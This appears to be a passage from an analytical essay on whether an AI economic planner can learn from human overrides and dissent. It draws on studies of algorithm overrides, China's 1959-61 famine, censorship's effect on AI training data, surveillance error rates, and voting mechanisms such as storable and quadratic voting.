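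The same limit won't suit every machine. If the school next to a machine closes for the summer, nearly every product needs cutting, but the worker can cut only two. In a simulation, a policy tailored to individual circumstances raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent, but the company has yet to show that this works on real machines.

### Correcting the facts instead of the decision

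People may do better if they correct an algorithm's inputs and leave the calculation to it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in the journal Management Science, describes a second experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, published in 2025, at an American chain of car-parts shops. This time people could adjust the forecasts that the inventory algorithm used, and profit rose by 4.92 per cent on average. The adjustments helped most for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

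The two car-parts experiments did not compare corrections with overrides directly, so other differences between them may explain the opposite results. But there is good reason to expect corrections to work better. If B's manager takes 55 tonnes of steel, the split improves only if the manager has calculated the right amount. If the manager instead reports that B's productivity is now 90, the planner can calculate the 55 tonnes and also raise the shadow price from 20 to 35, so that it values steel correctly everywhere else.

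A method by Flicker (2025), which the same overview describes, applies this idea to managers who order stock. It corrects a manager's forecast for bias and uses the result to calculate the order. In eight experiments, this did better than either the managers' own orders or an algorithm alone. The managers evidently had useful information but were poor at turning it into orders.

Both approaches require the person to be honest, since an exaggerated forecast can do as much harm as an exaggerated order.

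### Judges who did better than the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and 37,855 of their cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The law gives these judges an unusually narrow goal, which is to release most defendants before trial while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the release recommendations and 54 per cent of the detention recommendations.

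Simply counting misconduct would favour strict judges, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants with a rule that released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Some of those defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this by extending the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone below a given score. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

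About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. At 15.9 per cent, it was even higher than the 14.7 per cent that the researchers estimated for releasing everybody. (Releasing everybody would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.)

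The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had at least a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the algorithm from the rest. The division is rough because the stronger group may include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience and political party made no clear difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only facts that the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions and the weaker judges did worse than theirs,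 so whatever else the judges considered helped the stronger group and hurt the weaker one.

The weaker judges more often detained people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither predicted misconduct well. They also set money bail more often, while the stronger judges more often imposed conditions such as supervision or addiction treatment. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges did not noticeably change. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

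Little of this was local knowledge of the kind Hayek described. The judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report, without speaking to the defendant. A language model could read the same report, and Angelova and colleagues suggest giving algorithms the information that the best judges use. But adding details from the reports only slightly improved the model of the stronger judges, so most of what those judges did well remains unexplained.

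### Why people override at the wrong times

People may have useful information and still give it the wrong weight. According to the overview in Management Science, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, the shopkeeper predicts 140, and she always settles on 120. If she has heard that a rival shop is closing, 120 is probably too low because she has followed the algorithm too closely, but if she is only guessing, it is probably too high because she has not followed it closely enough.

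In three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people did better when they were told which inputs the algorithm used. This seems to conflict with *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review that concludes that explanations and transparency do not improve human oversight. Both could be right, because a list of inputs lets the shopkeeper see that the algorithm has no data on the rival shop, whereas an explanation of how it calculated 100 might not.

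The same review concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. It also describes how people start to concentrate on whatever the algorithm emphasises, without realising it. This could make overrides less informative over time. If the plan constantly draws the attention of B's staff to furnace temperatures, they may be less likely to notice that they could use A's offcuts.

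Some overrides come from habit. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommends price cuts. The software had raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a trial, but managers often ignored it when Zara introduced it more widely. They kept to their habit of setting prices by how long the stock would last. The longer a product would take to sell out, the more likely they were to depart from the recommendation.

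Zara began showing managers the revenue figure that the software was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. It then added a reference point to help them interpret the figure, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose from 46.4 per cent to about 56 per cent. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite cases in which users deviated because an algorithm left out relevant costs or incentives, and the algorithm improved once somebody found out why. Low compliance could therefore mean that users need help or that the algorithm needs improving. To find out which, somebody has to look at when users deviate, or ask them why.

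Drivers who ignore an algorithm's advice may have better reasons than habit. The overview in Management Science describes a field study by Liu and colleagues (2023) of a ride-sharing platform that advised its drivers where to go. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing. Such experience is close to what Hayek meant by local knowledge. But the study was about whether drivers followed the advice, so it can't show whether those who ignored it were right.

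Compliance can be misleading too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before standing for re-election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, possibly because judges who follow the algorithm get less of the blame if a defendant commits a crime. A planner would therefore be wrong to treat every manager's compliance as confirmation of its figures, since some managers comply only to avoid blame.

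### Deciding which overrides to accept

Unrestricted overrides worsened results in the first car-parts experiment and the bail court, and made no clear difference to overall profit at Zalando. Angelova and colleagues cite research on doctors with mixed results. Most departures from the guidelines for treating one heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since they have every reason to get their own treatment right.

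Human judgement did better in Wang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on loan applications, also described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The four arrangements tested differed in how much information evaluators had and whether they saw explanations of the algorithm's decisions. In all four, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The benefit was much larger when evaluators looked for signs of inconsistency in the algorithm's decisions and overrode those decisions. For example, an evaluator might notice that the algorithm had approved one applicant and rejected another who was nearly identical. Noticing this requires no information about the applicants beyond what the algorithm has.

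A planner could use several of these clues before the outcome of an override is clear. It could give more weight to people on the spot when a product is new, when the person is experienced, or when its recommendations are inconsistent. It could also use track records. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's performance in the earlier and later halves of their cases, and found a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The court could therefore have given more freedom to judges who had used it well, though it takes many cases to build a record.

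Zalando's method of ranking overrides by predicted profit is quicker, and it worked well enough to separate discounts worth keeping from the rest. But it depends on the company's forecast, which makes it risky for a planner whose forecast may be wrong. In the steel example, a planner that still records B's productivity as 60 predicts that moving 15 tonnes from A to B will lose 225, whether or not B has found a better method. If the planner accepted only overrides that it predicted would produce a gain, it would reject B's every time, even when B was right and the move would gain 225.

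To find such errors, the planner would have to allow some overrides that it expects to fail and check the results. In its first experiment, Zalando left some of the discounts with the worst predicted results in place for comparison. If it had blocked them all, it could not have learned whether those predictions were right.

The managers at Zalando also did not know about the experiment, so they could not adapt to it. If a planner used a permanent filter, people would learn which requests it accepts. A manager whose requests succeed only for new products might start describing old products as new.

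### Overrides without market prices

Zalando could measure the value of a discount in money because customers paid for the clothes and the company bought them at market prices. A planner for a whole economy could do something similar for consumer goods if it kept a consumer market, as Lange proposed. An override concerning a machine tool would be harder to judge, because the tool's value depends on what other factories make with it, and the planner would calculate that value from shadow prices. If the override responded to an error in the planner's data, the same error could distort the shadow prices used to judge it.

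The second car-parts experiment found that forecast accuracy alone was not a good enough measure of an override, because what mattered was the effect on profit. A large error in the forecast for a cheap part that nobody urgently needs does little harm, while a smaller error for a part that a production line can't run without can be serious. Without reliable prices, a planner would find it harder to tell these cases apart, and might fall back on checking whether an override made its forecasts more accurate.

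Experiments are also harder to run on a whole economy. Zalando could block some discounts and leave others alone because it had chosen groups of products that had little effect on one another. When a planner refuses B's request for steel, A keeps the steel, which also affects A's customers and suppliers. If A is in the comparison group, the experiment no longer compares B with a workshop unaffected by the refusal. A planner could still randomise between regions that trade little with each other, but it would have far fewer regions than Zalando had products.

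The people in these studies also had less to gain from a false override than B's manager does. A category manager does not keep the clothes she discounts. In an economy where an override brings a factory more steel, staff or electricity, the share of self-interested overrides could be much higher, and a filter that worked at Zalando might let many of them through.

The bail study's definition of a good decision is the hardest part to apply to an economic planner. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues evaluated them on that basis. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk defendant to keep her children out of care, and the defendant then misses a court date. Many people would defend the decision, but it would count against the judge under the study's measure. Similarly, a planner that judged objections only by whether its forecasts came true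 would count a dam's opponents as wrong once the dam produced the expected electricity, even if they had objected only to losing their valley.

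## What suppressing dissent does to the planner's information

A planner learns from objections to a dam that some people oppose it. If the planner starts punishing objectors, some of them will fall silent and others will praise the dam. The economist Timur Kuran calls the second response preference falsification, which means publicly stating views one does not hold in response to social or political pressure. It can mislead a planner more than silence does, because the planner can see that a village has sent in no comments, but false praise looks the same as real praise.

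### Why discontent appears suddenly

Kuran explained sudden political change by supposing that everyone has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will. Suppose 100 workshop managers all think the steel plan is bad. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two more will speak once two people have, a fourth once three have, a fifth once four have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. The planner only ever hears one complaint, because nobody is willing to speak second.

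Then one of the two managers who were waiting for two others to complain loses her bonus, and she is now angry enough to complain after only one other has. Her complaint prompts a third manager to complain, which prompts a fourth, and so on until all 100 are complaining. Recorded dissent has risen from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, although all the managers had thought from the start that the plan was bad. The day before, the planner's records would have looked the same if the other 99 managers had liked the plan. The managers could not have predicted the change either, since none of them knew the others' thresholds.

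Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, cites East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as cases where quiet anger suddenly brought down a government. Censorship helps rulers stop their opponents from organising, but it also makes it harder for them to find out what people think. In a planned economy, people may also keep quiet about how much food there is.

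### The famine of 1959 to 1961

China's famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other in history. By the late 1950s the central government controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food. It had banned private grain stores and private trade in grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move away.

During the Great Leap Forward, China's campaign of 1958 to 1961 to industrialise rapidly, many local leaders overstated harvests when they felt pressed to meet targets or hoped for promotion. The government later blamed the famine on bad weather and on these exaggerations, which it said had caused it to take too much grain. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, also found a fault in how the government set its grain quotas.

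The government aimed to take everything beyond what people needed to eat and to plant the next crop, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also set each region's quota in advance. Officials often needed more than a year to find out what a region had grown, so they based quotas on harvests from two or more years before and could not easily change them when a crop failed.

A made-up example with two counties of equal population shows what such quotas can do. Each county needs 60 units of grain to keep everyone alive, and the planner intends to leave each 100. The harvest then falls 15 per cent short in both.

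| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 150 |
| Quota | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 255 | 127.5 |
| Left after the quota | 55 | 77.5 |

People starve in A, even though A grew twice as much as B. The two counties together keep 132.5 units, although 120 would have been enough for everyone. If A's leaders had also exaggerated their past harvests by 10 per cent, A's quota would have been 230 and it would have kept only 25.

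The real figures have the same pattern. After the government had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had an average of about 2,329 calories of grain per person per day. Meng and colleagues estimate that preventing deaths required 804. In the famine years, unlike other years, more people died in the regions that produced more food per head. Meng and colleagues estimate that the quota system explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths, so other causes may also have contributed. Kung and Chen (2011), whom they cite, attribute about 16 per cent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders.

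Meng and colleagues suggest that the government may have had a reason not to adjust quotas to current reports. Local leaders had often understated their harvests to keep grain back, and they would gain nothing from understating a harvest if the report did not affect that year's quota. But a planner that guards against false reports this way also ignores a true report that the crop has failed.

In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned party leaders meeting in Lushan of the danger of famine. The government would not collect grain until October and November, so it had about three months to lower the quotas, and death rates did not peak until the following spring. Many leaders did not believe Peng, or blamed any shortages on lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao had Peng dismissed, and the party began a new campaign against critics of its policies. Any official who knew of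 hunger in his own district could now see the risk in reporting it. A purge in 1957 had already removed many of the statisticians who would have estimated the harvest.

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves. Meng and colleagues think leaders could have reduced both procurement and deaths by acting on Peng's warning.

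An AI planner with satellite images could estimate a harvest within days, rather than a year, and adjust the quotas before collecting any grain. It could use a method like that of Meng and colleagues, who distrusted the official figures from those years and so reconstructed each province's harvest from its weather, growing conditions, land area and rural population. Faster estimates would remove much of the delay that led to the quota system's share of the deaths.

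An AI planner would help less if leaders refused to believe its results. A county that delivers too little grain may be hiding some or may have none left, and the party ran campaigns against hiding. If leaders had already decided that shortfalls meant hoarding, they could use the planner's better data to search barns more thoroughly.

### Training AI on what people dare to write

An AI planner would learn about people partly from what they write. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes this writing less informative, because people who fear punishment hold back or disguise their views. AI trained on it then performs worse. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

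Yang tested the argument on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, the posts dated from the start of the pandemic, before companies had to censor discussion of it. Yang scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. With these scores, Yang could simulate people holding back or falsifying their views to different degrees, and measure how well AI trained on the resulting data picked out sensitive posts.

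The AI became less accurate as Yang simulated more repression. Its accuracy fell further in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and wrote things that were missing from the training data. Giving the AI more censored posts made almost no difference. Adding Chinese speakers' Twitter posts, which the censors could not reach, improved its accuracy significantly, but it still did much worse than AI trained on the full, uncensored set.

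Collecting more censored data helps little because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If managers never dare to report rusty steel, a planner learns no more about the rust from 10 million of their reports than from a thousand.

The experiment is limited evidence about planning. Yang simulated the self-censorship and measured accuracy by agreement with a company's censorship model, which is different from knowing what people want. A system that fails to recognise a forbidden joke might still work out from unsold loaves that people dislike the bread. Today's large language models also learn from text from around the world, so they start with some of the foreign data that Yang had to add.

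Foreign data may not be enough, though. Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people on Chinese platforms use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear abroad, so human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese people writing on Western platforms to use plain language so that the censors cannot collect examples of the code.

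A reader of Farrell's article compared the censors' need for foreign posts to an old joke in which the Soviets, after communism has conquered the world, keep Finland capitalist so that they know what things cost. A planner for the whole world would have no foreign prices or foreign critics to learn from.

Censorship also changes the balance of the text that remains. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, found that AI learns different word associations for subjects such as democracy, freedom and collective action from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, than from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese-language Wikipedia about 1.3 million (Yang 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*), so a developer who trains a model on both without adjusting for the difference in size will give it far more censored text.

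Propaganda adds to the problem. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large open collection of Chinese web pages for long passages shared with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding official sites would leave most of them in. After the researchers trained a small model on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time.

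An AI planner could mislead itself in the same way. Suppose it announces an excellent harvest and thousands of local papers and websites repeat the announcement. If the planner's next version learns from those pages, it may treat the repetitions as independent evidence that the harvest was excellent.

Censoring the AI itself can also disrupt practical tasks. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with two scholars of Chinese censorship, Jennifer Pan of Stanford describes asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall. When the conversation reached something about Mao, the whole exchange disappeared, including the ticket information and opening times. A food planner could fail more seriously in this way if crop failure became a forbidden subject. But Pan and Margaret Roberts, the other scholar, both say that Chinese models do very well on most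 non-political work. Nobody yet knows how often political limits disrupt tasks that seem unrelated to politics.

### Ten real threats in a million people

A government that punishes dissent has to decide whom to treat as a threat. When an AI system gives people risk scores, somebody must choose the score at which the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment creates new grievances. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

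In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably flag all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic. That is true only while the error rate stays at 1 per cent. If the system still catches all ten, the result improves quickly as the rate falls:

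| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |

A second check can have a similar effect. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, it reduces 10,000 false alarms to 100. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that human checks cause a bottleneck, but AI could do some of the checking. Better AI can therefore reduce both kinds of error, though somebody must still choose a threshold. The single accuracy figure is also a poor guide, since a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

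Their other arguments are harder to answer with better AI. People who know which words or journeys attract attention will avoid them, so the system has to keep learning from behaviour that changes in response to it. Officials also distort the data. They may suppress reports when their superiors want calm, or inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. And with only ten real cases in a million people, a system has few examples to learn from.

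China's pandemic controls illustrate some of these problems. A green, yellow or red health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. After that, a red code could mean either that someone was an infection risk or that they had complained about a bank. In November, people protested in several cities with blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a filter to detect. The government lifted many of the restrictions on 7 December.

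Anastasopoulos and Lian call the reversal "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until discontent breaks out, then abruptly loosens it. The episode fits their account, but the economic strain of the lockdowns also pushed the government to relax them, so it does not show that surveillance errors caused the reversal.

The dilemma matters less for much of what an economic planner needs to detect. Suppose productivity has risen at 100 of 1,000 workshops. A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time will find 99 of them and wrongly flag nine others, so about 92 per cent of its alarms will be real. The planner can visit the flagged workshops, and a false alarm wastes only a visit. When the police act on a false alarm, an innocent person may go to prison, and the neighbours become more careful about what they say.

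### What a planner can learn from protests

A government can also learn by allowing some protests. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen built a formal model of this in 2013 and applied it to China. Without competitive elections or a free press, a central government struggles to find out which groups are dangerously unhappy and which local officials are behaving badly. It can learn about both by tolerating small protests over narrow economic grievances, such as unpaid wages.

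In Lorentzen's model, protests are most frequent where discontent is neither very high nor very low. Where few people are unhappy, there is little to protest about, and where most are, the authorities may consider even a small protest too dangerous to allow. A planner therefore can't use the number of protests as a simple measure of discontent, because more protests may mean that people are angrier or that the authorities have become more tolerant.

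Workers who give up a day's pay and take some risk to protest outside a factory probably have a real grievance, just as a workshop that accepts a modest penalty to override the plan probably has a good reason. But tolerating only narrow complaints limits what the planner can learn. It may find out that builders at a dam have not been paid, while people who oppose the dam itself still keep quiet.

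Preventing protests affects information differently, by making the protests that still happen more surprising. Andirin and colleagues (2025) model a government that can pay to stop a protest it expects. Suppose prevention costs the government 10 and a protest would cost it 100. It then pays to prevent any protest with more than a 10 per cent chance of happening. If prevention always works, the only protests that still happen are those that seemed at most 10 per cent likely. If AI reduces the cost of prevention to 2, that threshold falls to 2 per cent, so there are fewer protests and each is more surprising.

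Preventing unrest also makes the forecasts harder to check. If the police arrest the organisers in every town where the system predicts unrest, nobody finds out how many of those towns would have stayed quiet anyway. Zalando avoided the same problem by leaving some unpromising discounts in place, but a government that fears for its survival is less likely to leave some towns alone as a test.

### Finding out without open dissent

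Rulers have other ways of learning what people think. Farrell mentions petition systems and opinion polls whose results only officials see. If the planner could question the 100 managers in private, and they trusted it to keep their answers secret, all of them would say the plan was bad. A planner with a record of punishing critics and access to everyone's messages would have trouble earning that trust.

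The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) that communist governments in Europe and China learned a good deal through channels such as citizens' complaints and informers' reports. Complaints were useful because people volunteered them in the hope of getting help. A fall in complaints could be a bad sign, since people who no longer expect help stop asking for it.

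AI could also let the central government bypass officials who hide bad news, as Roberts points out in the interview with Truex. But China still relies on many human intermediaries. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), mentions neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, all of which could pass on distorted information.

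Evidence from China suggests that autocracies benefit from AI. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared records of unrest across the country with government purchases of facial recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products for both government and commercial customers.

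In *China*, the economist David Yang (2024) gives a broader reason to doubt that autocracies are always badly informed. Yang describes an older form of autocracy that relied on coercion and so knew little about its people. China moved away from this by giving people economic reasons to support the government, and by using its bureaucracy and technology to collect more information. But Yang thinks China might return to the older form, using technology for control, if growth slows while people's aspirations remain high.

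### Staying in power and running an economy

The Chinese Communist Party remained in power after the famine. According to Meng and colleagues, it limited reports of the famine, understated the deaths, blamed the weather and corrupt officials, and let peasants punish local leaders. Its information was good enough to keep it in power, even though the party had failed to feed tens of millions of people.

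A ruler who wants to stay in power needs to know who is organising, where they meet and whether the army is loyal. Running an economy well requires far more varied information, such as which presses jam, which counties have run out of grain and which goods people do not want. Surveillance can be very good at gathering the first kind of information without helping much with the second. If workers gather outside a factory because their wages are three months late, a camera can identify them and the police can send them home, which improves the unrest figures but leaves the wages unpaid.

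The study by Beraja and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to, because it measures unrest, which can fall either when the government fixes what people are angry about or when people are afraid to protest. A planner that judged its own performance by unrest would count both as success.

The two kinds of information overlap, since hungry people may revolt. After the famine, the government reduced its share of the grain harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, and did not bring back the most extreme policies. A regime that suppresses dissent can therefore correct its mistakes, but in this case the correction came only after millions had died.

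Fear of revolt also gives rulers a reason to find out what is wrong. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns that current autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit on repression. A government that no longer feared disobedient soldiers or crowds in the street would have less reason to find out why people were unhappy.

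## Channels that let dissent through

A planner can build channels for objections into its own rules, so that it learns about mistakes before people protest in the streets. Each channel requires something of the objector, such as a payment, a signed statement or the use of one of a few permitted objections. A payment gives the planner a price, a statement gives it a reason, and a limited objection indicates how much the matter counts to the objector, but every such channel can fail.

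### A fixed number of objections

Suppose workshop B receives ten steel orders a year, and each accepted objection moves 15 tonnes from A to B. For each order, there is a 20 per cent chance that B's current job raises its productivity from 60 to 90. As before, moving the steel gains the economy 225 if B's productivity rises and loses it 225 if not. B pays nothing for steel, so it gains in both cases, by 637.5 or 187.5 respectively. If objections are unlimited, B's manager objects to all ten orders, and the economy loses an average of 1,350 a year if the planner accepts them all.

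If the manager can object only twice, the best use of both objections is on orders where B gains 637.5. The economy then gains about 233 on average. The result is imperfect because the number of real cases varies. In a year with three, one goes unheard, and in a year with one, the manager spends the spare objection on a false case. Such mismatches matter less as the number of decisions grows:

| Decisions | Objections allowed | Objections that are false | Share of the possible gain achieved |
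|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 24% | 52% |
| 100 | 20 | 8% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 95% |

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) proved a general version of this result. They begin with two people who disagree about a yes-or-no decision. If asked how strongly they feel, both will say "very". But if they face two such decisions, a mediator can ask each person which matters more, and neither gains by naming the wrong one. With K decisions, each person must report each strength of feeling as often as it normally occurs. The share of decisions on which this rule forces anyone to lie shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. In a *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) loosened one bound in the argument, but the theorem still holds.

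Unlike VCG, the method needs no payments, and people who coordinate their reports gain less as K grows. But the planner must know how often real cases occur, and the cases must be independent. If a rebuilt furnace makes all ten of B's orders wrong, B's two objections correct only two of them, leaving eight mistakes at a cost of 1,800. The vending-machine company's limit of two reductions had the same weakness when a school closed for the summer. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider a seller who happens to value nearly everything highly, and let such a person withdraw from the whole arrangement. A planner could instead let B pay for an inspection once its objections run out.

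If unused objections expire in December, an objection made in March is better evidence than one made in December. A selfish manager will save objections for real problems until the last orders of the year, then use whatever objections are left whether or not there is a real problem.

Storable votes apply a similar idea to committees. Casella (2005) considers a committee that meets regularly, where a majority that hardly cares can always defeat a minority that cares a great deal. Storable votes let members save their votes for the decisions that matter most to them. Suppose five members each have three votes to use across three decisions, and two of them badly want to stop a dam. If those two put all their votes on the dam and the other three spread theirs evenly, the dam loses by six votes to three. If the majority also cares most about the dam, it can cast nine votes and win. Casella, Palfrey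 and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, found more generally that the minority wins only when it feels strongly and the majority does not.

Storable votes can work even when people do not calculate perfectly. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested them in a laboratory for *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*. Participants departed from the theoretically best strategy but cast more votes when they cared more, and the results were almost as efficient as the theory predicted. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey data from student elections to estimate the effect of giving each voter one bonus vote. A minority with particularly intense preferences would win at least one contest an estimated 15 to 30 per cent of the time, and when it did, total welfare would rise in 85 to 95 per cent of cases.

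### Paying for votes and betting on facts

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes for a total price equal to the square of the number they buy, so two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. A voter who has v votes pays about 2v for one more. She stops buying when that price equals what another vote is worth to her, so somebody who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price has this property, provided that all voters agree on the chance that one more vote will change the result. A flat price per vote would let the voter who cares most dominate. A price that rose very steeply would lead everyone to buy about one vote, as in an ordinary election.

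If ten people each gain 1 from a dam and three each lose 4, the dam does more harm than good, but it wins an ordinary vote ten to three. Under quadratic voting, the opponents could cast four votes each and win twelve to ten.

If votes cost money, rich people can afford more of them. Lalley and Weyl therefore give everyone the same number of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, accepts that equal credits would answer the objection about wealth, but warns that whoever sets the agenda might become more powerful.

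Hanson worries most about collusion, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) also identifies it as the main concern. Suppose A cares only about getting a press and B only about getting a furnace, and each has 100 credits. Voting separately, each can buy 10 votes for its favourite. If both instead put 50 credits on each project, the press and the furnace get about 14 votes each. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that, in general, two such voters each multiply their power by √2 by colluding.

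*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) estimates that in an electorate the size of California's, three to seven people with extreme preferences could do serious damage if nobody expected them to collude. But each would be tempted to let the others pay for the votes. In the case Weyl works through, this raises the number needed to nearly 100, a group the authorities might well notice. These calculations are approximate. An AI agent acting for each workshop could also probably arrange such deals more easily than people can. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against high-stakes political use without more small trials. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) reports a modest test of storable votes and quadratic voting on four propositions prepared for California's 2016 ballot. Both methods gave minorities some victories and raised estimated welfare compared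 with majority voting.

A prediction market pays people for being right about facts. Suppose a contract pays 100 if a dam produces less electricity than the planner promised. A price of 20 suggests that traders put the chance at about 20 per cent. An engineer who believes it is 60 per cent expects to make 40 on each contract. By buying, she pushes up the price and warns the planner without having to argue with her superiors.

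For most questions in an economy, though, few people would trade. Hardly anybody knows whether one particular press will fail, and nobody wants to bet against the foreman who does. Hanson's remedy is a program that always offers to trade, at prices set by a formula. The planner chooses a number b that determines how much it is willing to lose. If a trader moves the implied chance from p to the true chance q, she earns on average

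b × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

With b = 1,000, the engineer expects to earn about 382 by moving the probability from 20 to 60 per cent, and a program that starts at 50 per cent can lose at most 693 on each question. A planner could afford this for large dams, but covering a million presses could cost hundreds of millions.

A foreman could bet that the press will break and then break it himself. Rich traders can distort prices for a while, although this gives better-informed traders a chance to profit. If the planner cancels the dam because of the market's warning, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. The planner would learn only how much electricity to expect, even from a perfect forecast, and the people in the valley may object to the dam no matter how much it produces.

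### Anonymity, appeals and independent figures

In the last section, 100 managers kept quiet about a bad plan because they feared punishment. A planner can estimate how many of them object, without learning which ones, by using a survey method called randomised response. Each manager tosses a coin in private, says "bad" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Any manager who says "bad" can then attribute the answer to the coin. If 30 managers think the plan is bad, about 65 will say "bad", 50 because their coins landed heads and 15 of the other 50 because they mean it. To estimate the share who object, the planner doubles the share of "bad" answers and subtracts one, which gives 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30.

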